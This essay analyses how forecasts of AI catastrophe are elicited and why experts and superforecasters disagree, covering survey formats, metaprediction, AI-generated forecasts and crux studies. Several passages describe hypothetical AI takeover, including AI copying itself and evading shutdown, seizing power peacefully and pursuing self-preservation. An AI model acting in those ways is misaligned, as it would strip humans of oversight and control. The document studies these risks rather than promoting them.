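The follow-up survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which lowered the estimates. Readers discussed this under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a forum post about the tournament. One thought that a list of very rare events would lower people's answers more than the switch to odds would. Another expected a large drop even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. This reader added that 1 in 1,000 sounds high even though it equals 0.1%, which sounds low, so someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" may have to give a much lower probability when answering in odds.

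They also discussed an experiment that could settle it. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. A second would see more ordinary events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. A third would see the rare events as odds, as in the original follow-up. Comparing the first group with the third would isolate the effect of the format, and comparing the second with the third would isolate the effect of the examples.

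Research on weather forecasts slightly favors the examples. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments in which it made little difference whether people received a forecast as a frequency or as a probability. It mattered much more whether the forecast matched the decision they had to make. But the participants were reading forecasts, not producing them, and weather forecasters rarely need probabilities as small as one in a million.

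### Would experts change their answers too?

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts already held considered views on the risks, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than the public is.

The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but replied that "less" could still mean a lot, because the public's estimates had moved by nearly six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters' estimates might move by three and experts' by four, which would still be a massive change.

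Those hypothetical numbers would also nearly close the gap between superforecasters and experts. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance and the median expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much. Dividing the first by 1,000 and the second by 10,000 leaves 0.00038% and 0.0003%, which would make the superforecasters slightly more worried than the experts. Nobody has shown that this would happen. But if the two groups react differently to the format, some of the gap between them is due to the format, and only an experiment on both groups can measure how much.

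Another complaint was that the tournament's background material on AI had suggested an answer. It listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The critic who counted them asked whether it was a coincidence that the experts' median ended up near 5%, which appears four times. The concern is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen.

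The superforecasters had the same list and gave a median of 0.38%, so the list didn't determine the answer. The critic explains this by saying that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors, which may be true but would fit almost any result. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that others saw the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the extreme position and didn't want to go beyond it. If so, the list lowered the highest answers, and the participants' actual disagreement was wider than the spread of their answers.

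Earlier estimates are evidence too, and forecasters should consider them. But four people who have read each other's work and all say 5% don't provide four independent pieces of evidence. Organizers could show the list of earlier estimates to a random half of the participants, which would at least show how much seeing it affects their answers.

### Measuring very small probabilities

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written jointly with the institute, Morris (2023) describes how people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once asked to think about it, so asking changes the answer. The post proposed testing whether top forecasters can judge very rare events without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities.

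It also proposed asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. This spares respondents from producing a number with many zeros. However, the comparison is itself an example of a rare event, and such examples may be what lowered the public's answers. A careful survey would give different respondents different comparisons.

Readers also suggested having people first pick an order of magnitude, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Another suggestion was to show respondents what their answers imply and let them revise. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics could be told that she is attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics. The same kind of check would have caught the lightning comparison. Another reader noted that the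 tournament's extinction questions required the population to fall to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%. He guessed that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%, and wanted the institute to ask about several levels in between.

Two years later, in the dispute over LEAP's slow scenario, Bouchard cited the 750,000-fold change as proof that presentation matters. Connacher Murphy of LEAP answered that this mixed up the measurement of low probabilities with the phrasing of questions. Murphy also said that LEAP was testing both framing and the way it collects answers, and would share more about the tests.

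Neither those tests nor the results of the 2023 plan appear to have been published by late 2026. Murphy's distinction protects most of LEAP's questions, which are about quantities or events with a substantial chance of happening, but not forecasts like the 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow.

### Predicting what the panel will say

A survey can ask for a *metaprediction*, a forecast of what other respondents will say, instead of the probability of an event. LEAP used this form for its question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" in 2030.

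The report by Murphy and colleagues and the post announcing it, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, both first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a share of votes isn't a probability. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress the probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and a share b to choose it otherwise. The share she should expect on average is

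p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Here are two forecasters who give practically the same answer:

| | Probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 3% | 23.1% |

B thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as A does, but A is less confident that the panel would recognize ordinary progress. The expected share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the forecaster thinks the panel will be unanimous and right.

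Even the expected share is the best answer only under some scoring rules. LEAP scores these forecasts by squared error, which rewards reporting the average. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 15% for A and 3% for B. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out during a survey.

Metaprediction also tends to bring forecasters' answers closer together. If two forecasters both expect 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 15% otherwise, a 20-point difference between their probabilities of rapid progress becomes an 11-point difference between their answers.

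The institute asked indirectly partly so that LEAP could score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the example of a stubborn man who will call progress rapid whatever happens. His own opinion in 2030 would be uninformative, but he can still make a useful forecast of what his peers will say. Questions about other people can also draw out opinions that respondents would be embarrassed to state as their own.

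The 2022 tournament used a similar method for questions with distant deadlines, rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are right, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical opinion has an advantage whether or not that opinion is correct.

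Murphy at first defended presenting LEAP's result as a probability, provided the report added the words "best matching". A blogger called titotal then took up the argument, and by December 2, 2025, Bouchard records, the institute had changed the report. The report now says the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also reworded its announcement.

The correction fixed the description but couldn't change the answers. The question ran to three and a half pages with its scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving his own probability instead of a vote share. The 23% therefore averages answers to two different questions, in unknown proportions. Karger said the error had no large effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, but readers lost their most direct answer to how likely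 the experts think rapid progress is.

Titotal's remedy was to ask each respondent first for the probability, then for the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with her if her view of progress were correct. The first answer would show what she believes, and LEAP could score the other two.

### Asking AI models instead

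Human respondents get tired, and they remember how they answered the previous version of a question. AI models don't have these problems if each question goes into a new session. On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI forecasts of catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO reports the median forecast of the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

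AIRO's main threshold is the death of at least 10% of humanity, which makes its forecasts roughly comparable with LEAP's:

| Catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting the AI risk from the total for 2050 leaves 2.5 points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. This is rough arithmetic on medians, but it suggests the models and experts disagree mostly about AI.

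AIRO also covers smaller harms. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees this as an advantage, because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn from them about the larger ones. He reports AIRO's forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, down from 6% at launch a few weeks earlier. A median of four forecasts can move that much without any news. If the models' forecasts are 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, the median is 6%, and replacing the 7% forecast with a new model's forecast of 4% lowers the median to 4.5%.

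The 6% might have been different if the question had asked for odds instead of a percentage. The closest published test of this seems to be *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), which tried many ways of instructing a model to forecast. One prompt told the model to start from how often similar events had happened, and another to explain what chain of events had led to the outcome. But these prompts all asked for a percentage, so they tested advice on how to reason, not the form of the answer. Someone could put the public survey's two formats to AIRO's models thousands of times for little money. The result would show whether AIRO's numbers depend on the format, though not how human experts react to it.

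AIRO also asks for conditional forecasts, such as the risk if AI capabilities turn out higher than expected six months from now. The models may be less reliable on these. AI forecasters have caught up with the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The people he spoke to thought the models had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

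### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

At launch, AIRO's models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at between 1.5% (Opus 5) and 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a factor of five. The six Samotsvety forecasters, who answered a different question, gave estimates that differed by up to a factor of 40. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their narrower range does not necessarily mean they are converging on the truth.

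*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

Correlated errors make extra forecasts less valuable. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

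n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.77, four models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, four people are worth 2.5.

Spiro's comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and every model's forecast is compared with the same outcome. Two models that answer about 50% to every question would both be about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even if they shared no bias. The human figures come from another study, which may have measured errors differently.

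All three models also gave probabilities that were too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Taking a median doesn't remove an error that every model makes in the same direction. If newer models had even part of this tendency to overestimate on questions about catastrophe, it could account for AIRO's entire 6%. They may not have it, since the best of them now match superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but that benchmark can't include catastrophes of this size.

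Like the participants in the 2022 tournament, the models have presumably also been exposed to published estimates of AI risk, including estimates of 5%. Anyone who treats AIRO as a second opinion on the human forecasts may therefore be counting some of the same opinions twice.

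## Having respondents compare assumptions and argue

When one respondent says 20% and another says 1%, a survey writer can only guess why, but the respondents could find out by talking to each other. One may learn that the other read the question differently, or hear an argument that changes her mind. Either could bring their answers closer together, but better wording could have prevented only the misreading.

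### Clearing up the question first

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a procedure for this kind of discussion. Victoria Hemming, Mark Burgman and colleagues set it out in a 2018 guide in an ecology journal. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows everyone the group's answers without names, and the experts discuss why the answers differ. Afterwards each expert privately gives a new estimate, and the facilitator averages these. The experts don't have to reach agreement. They can ask one another what they meant, whereas experts in the Delphi study of AI risks could only read one another's reasons.

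Suppose two experts are asked how likely AI is to kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050, and they answer 20% and 1%. In the discussion, the more worried expert mentions that she counted a nuclear war fought over AI chips. The group decides to leave such wars out, and she lowers her estimate to 8%. The average falls from 10.5% to 4.5%, and the ratio between the two estimates falls from 20 to 8, though neither expert has changed her mind about what will happen.

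The usual protocol collects only two estimates, so it can't separate the effect of agreeing on what the question means from the effect of argument. A survey writer could add a third estimate after the experts have agreed on the meaning but before they debate the answer. Any change up to that point would come mostly from wording, and any later change from argument or from social pressure, which private answers reduce but don't eliminate.

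Discussion also misses any assumption that nobody mentions. If all the experts assume that governments will do nothing, the subject may never come up.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people far more time to argue. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, who forecast in four stages. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded them for persuasive explanations.

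Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the medians for harm from AI by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |

Neither group persuaded the other much. The experts' estimates were over five times the other group's even for the death of a tenth of humanity, so the two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

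The two groups were much closer on near-term questions. The median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's online reference article *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred.

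The experts' Olympiad date was less wrong, which counts in their favor. But it is weak evidence about who is right on extinction unless faster progress makes extinction much more likely, and the two sides disagree about that too.

Some readers of the tournament's results blamed the format for participants' failure to persuade each other. Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, and team discussion dwindled over the months. The writer Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never been properly exposed to the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who already agreed with them.

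### Eleven against eleven

The institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023, in its study of concerned and skeptical forecasters. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, which *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes as a method in which investigators with clashing theories design studies together to test their competing predictions. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the institute's study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025).

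The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given AI extinction by 2100 less than 1% in the tournament. The organizers expected the 11 concerned participants, who were safety researchers and generalists with a knowledge of AI, to say more than 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know which of four explanations accounted for the gap:

- The groups hadn't engaged with each other enough, or didn't understand each other.
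- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters beyond AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

The definition of existential catastrophe was unusually exact. It required human extinction, or a period of at least a million years, beginning before 2100, in which world economic output stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stayed below 1 million. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. A panel vote is a practical way to avoid defining causation, but it would be impossible if humanity were extinct.

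Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. In the calls, one person from each side summarized the other's view, and the two looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The skeptics also read essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists on AI risk.

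| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio of the medians fell from 250 to about 170, and little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public had begun to react to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the definition, so at least part of that participant's decrease came from classifying outcomes differently. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, and one gave no reason. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so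 they didn't clearly move in either direction.

The skeptics also disagreed with one another. Their highest final estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, a far larger ratio than between the two groups' medians. One skeptic, identified by the pseudonym Claire, had started at 0.0000001%. Still, the skeptics' final estimates were all within 2 percentage points of each other.

At the end of the study, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the opposing case mostly matched the other side's own. But the concerned group's summary of its case began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely, and a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study noticed that the skeptics' summary of that case left this claim out. The omission matters because counting steps to survival instead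 of steps to catastrophe can greatly change the estimate.

Still, lack of engagement is a poor explanation for the skeptics' low estimates after 80 hours of work. But the result may not apply to everyone, because the organizers chose people who held strongly opposed views and could defend them well. Such people are probably harder to persuade than someone who has never thought about the subject. At Harvard, about a third of the audience gave a higher answer after an hour.

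### Widening the definition

One critic objected that the definition leaves out most of the AI takeovers that would count as existential catastrophes. AI systems that seized power might run a booming economy and keep some humans around, out of slight kindness or for reasons of their own. They might also take over without killing many people, by gaining legal rights, respecting most property and gradually coming to own nearly everything. Humanity would have permanently lost control of its future, but its population and economic output could stay well above the study's thresholds.

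The critic guessed that the definition covers only about a quarter of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI takeover. If so, someone who puts that risk at 40% should answer 10%, and would barely have qualified for the concerned group.

The researchers originally wanted a broader definition, closer to the permanent loss of humanity's potential. But they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger.

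As a check, they also asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%, so the groups' disagreement was not only about whether a few people in remote places would survive. But the check doesn't fully resolve the objection, because a takeover that kills few people also falls below the 60% threshold.

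Participants also estimated the year, if any, when AI will have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never. Some participants didn't consider this kind of displacement bad, so the answers don't measure catastrophe. But the 405-year gap suggests that the groups would still disagree widely about what happens by 2100 under a definition that included peaceful takeovers.

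At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The set covered harm from human misuse of AI as well as from AI with bad goals.

| Event | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
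| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of them in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

Measured as a ratio, the gap between the groups mostly closes when the event changes from existential catastrophe to the broader outcomes, even with the deadline still at 2100. Extending the deadline to 1,000 years closes most of the rest. Measured in percentage points, the gap by 2100 is wider for the broader outcomes than for existential catastrophe, and it shrinks only when the deadline is extended. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100. The skeptics' medians were 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned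 group.

This is the study's strongest evidence that specification matters, but part of the agreement comes from combining different fears in one question. The concerned group's median probability that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the skeptics' 0.02%. The skeptics gave the higher median for a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% against the concerned group's 2%. A question that covers both events makes the two groups look more alike than a question about extinction or takeover alone would.

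The skeptics also had different circumstances in mind. They gave a median probability of 20.4%, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, perhaps because of its cost or because people decide against it. Some skeptics expected machines to lag in physical skills, or a "long tail" of important jobs to need humans even after AI could do over 95% of mental work. A scenario writer could turn at least some of these predictions about the technology into conditions of the scenario.

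### What a crux is worth

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of another four. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

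An event that would transform someone's view is not very useful as a crux if she is sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured how much uncertainty about the catastrophe a forecaster should expect to lose by learning the answer. Their published figures fit the standard formula from information theory, where the uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

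This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the value of learning about C is

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))].

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, less than the size of those changes may suggest. The concerned group's better cruxes had roughly this value. For each person's own best question, the median value was about 5% among the concerned and 10% among the skeptics.

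The consistency rule for conditional forecasts also limits how much the skeptics can expect to change their minds. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% probability to learning something that would raise it to 1%.

A question can also be informative without reducing disagreement. To see whether a crux would bring two people together, we have to compare the gap between them now with the gap they should expect after learning the answer. The crux that did best by this test was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. These are the answers of Blake and Yael, the pseudonyms of the pair with the median result:

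| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 115 |
| Catastrophe, if the finding is positive | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 139 |
| Catastrophe, if it isn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 99 |

Blake and Yael would disagree more after a positive finding and less after a negative one. Combining their two probabilities of a positive finding gives about 22%, so the expected gap is roughly 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points, about one point smaller than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%.

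That point comes almost entirely from their disagreement about the finding. If Blake and Yael gave the finding the same probability, the expected gap in points would equal the current gap, as long as Yael's estimate stayed above Blake's. Anyone who expects to lower her estimate on average should, to be consistent, lower it now.

A crux works best when people disagree about whether something will happen but agree on how it would change the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which one person puts extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. They differ because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%, so by 2030 their disagreement would almost disappear. The real skeptics and concerned participants mostly weren't like this, and often disagreed both about whether the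 event would happen and about how it would change the risk.

The expected reduction is small, but a surprising event could still change the estimates a lot. After a positive METR finding, the median skeptic would raise the estimate tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%, so the ratio of the medians would fall from 250 to 25. This possibility hardly affects the expected gap because the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

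### Questions that moved people in opposite directions

Some events would move the groups' estimates further apart. One question asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, will have halved their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if they had and rise to about 32% if they hadn't. The median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change in either case. Both groups thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds that much, so they should expect the answer to widen the gap.

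Participants disagreed, even within the groups, about explosive growth, defined as the world economy growing by over 15% in some year before 2070. The median probability was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the skeptics. Ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four expected no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that such AI exists. A scenario that specifies only the growth would let each respondent assume either one.

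Similarly, on the METR question, a skeptic called James pointed out that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the discovery might lead people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants thought it would be reassuring if testers were good enough to catch such behavior in time. Someone who expects dangerous AI will tend to picture an alarming version of an event, while a skeptic pictures one that only technically meets the criteria, though both might react the same way to the same actual event. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong, a discussion site, was confused by several definitions and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others because it would take a team of human engineers.

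Clearer criteria and more time would both help here. Participants answered nearly the same METR question twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The concerned group's median probability of a positive finding was 40% on the quick version and 25% on the slow one. Another question asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if two AI disasters with rising death tolls occurred. The concerned group's median answer was 37% in the quick forecast and 17% in the slow one, so the disasters raised the median participant's concern in the first but lowered it in the second. Individual answers to the slow version ranged from 6% to 90%.

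People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular government policies would have little effect on their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. Learning whether the US economy will grow by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government will require tests before companies deploy AI systems, would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Progress in AI programming would have left the median skeptic's estimate at 0.12%, which is why the tournament's errors about AI progress do little to resolve the disagreement about risk.

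### Looking for better cruxes

Perhaps the participants didn't find the right questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a more systematic search for them, which the institute ran from May 2022 to October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some events were conditional on earlier ones, so the list forms a branching tree.

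The interviews produced 75 questions with detailed criteria. One was whether AI systems would, by 2030, take drastic administrative action against a country's population, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of it for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This question is much easier to judge than "AI gets out of control", and it also covers harm in which nobody dies.

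McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight people, seven of them superforecasters and one with a similar record, made the forecasts used to measure how informative each question was. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. Among those that resolve later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

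The ninefold advantage is still small in absolute terms. The question about administrative action removed 3.55% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, and the best question from the forecasting sites removed 0.28%. The comparison also slightly favors the interviews, because forecasting sites choose questions that interest their users and don't try to predict extinction.

All eight raters were relatively skeptical forecasters, so their ratings indicate which questions would inform skeptics, not which would bring skeptics closer to the worried experts. As in the adversarial collaboration, the two groups seemed to value different evidence. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also cared about advanced capabilities and whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI with human values. The method also takes a lot of work, since producing the questions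 required more than 20 interviews. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, or using language models for part of the work.

### Why the rest of the gap remains

Teaching skeptics the main arguments would help if they haven't already encountered them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals, about 10% of the people he had emailed. He asked how well they knew safety concepts such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, including self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

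People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Safety researchers, who were 9% of the sample, know the vocabulary and tend to be worried, so they could produce some of the correlation.

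Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The 2023 skeptics are better evidence against the theory that skeptics just need to read more. They had studied instrumental convergence and could explain why it worried others, but their median estimate was still 0.12%.

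Field found that opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as an agent that will try to preserve itself. Two people with these different views can read "advanced AI system" and imagine different machines. Scenario writers can specify which kind they mean, but then the disagreement shifts to which kind people will build.

The 2023 groups also started from different comparisons. The skeptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group noted that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely beside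 machines smarter than they are.

In theory, talking should overcome some of this. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on, their estimates must be equal. But the theorem doesn't apply to people who start with different priors, and Rosenberg and colleagues think these groups did. The groups also heard plenty of arguments in two months of conversation but got very little new evidence about what AI will do.

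They also disagreed about how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post suggested that this might come from the positions themselves rather than from temperament. Skeptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will come. Another commenter agreed but didn't think this excused the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade a group selected for good forecasting records. That is a reasonable point, but the skeptics generally distrusted long arguments, so they would have been hard to persuade even if this one were sound.

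Finally, neither group put much weight on the other's judgment. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their own estimate to 1% if the typical superforecaster from the tournament came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI, but wouldn't change it if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. Gus, one of the skeptics, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him. Since they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds.
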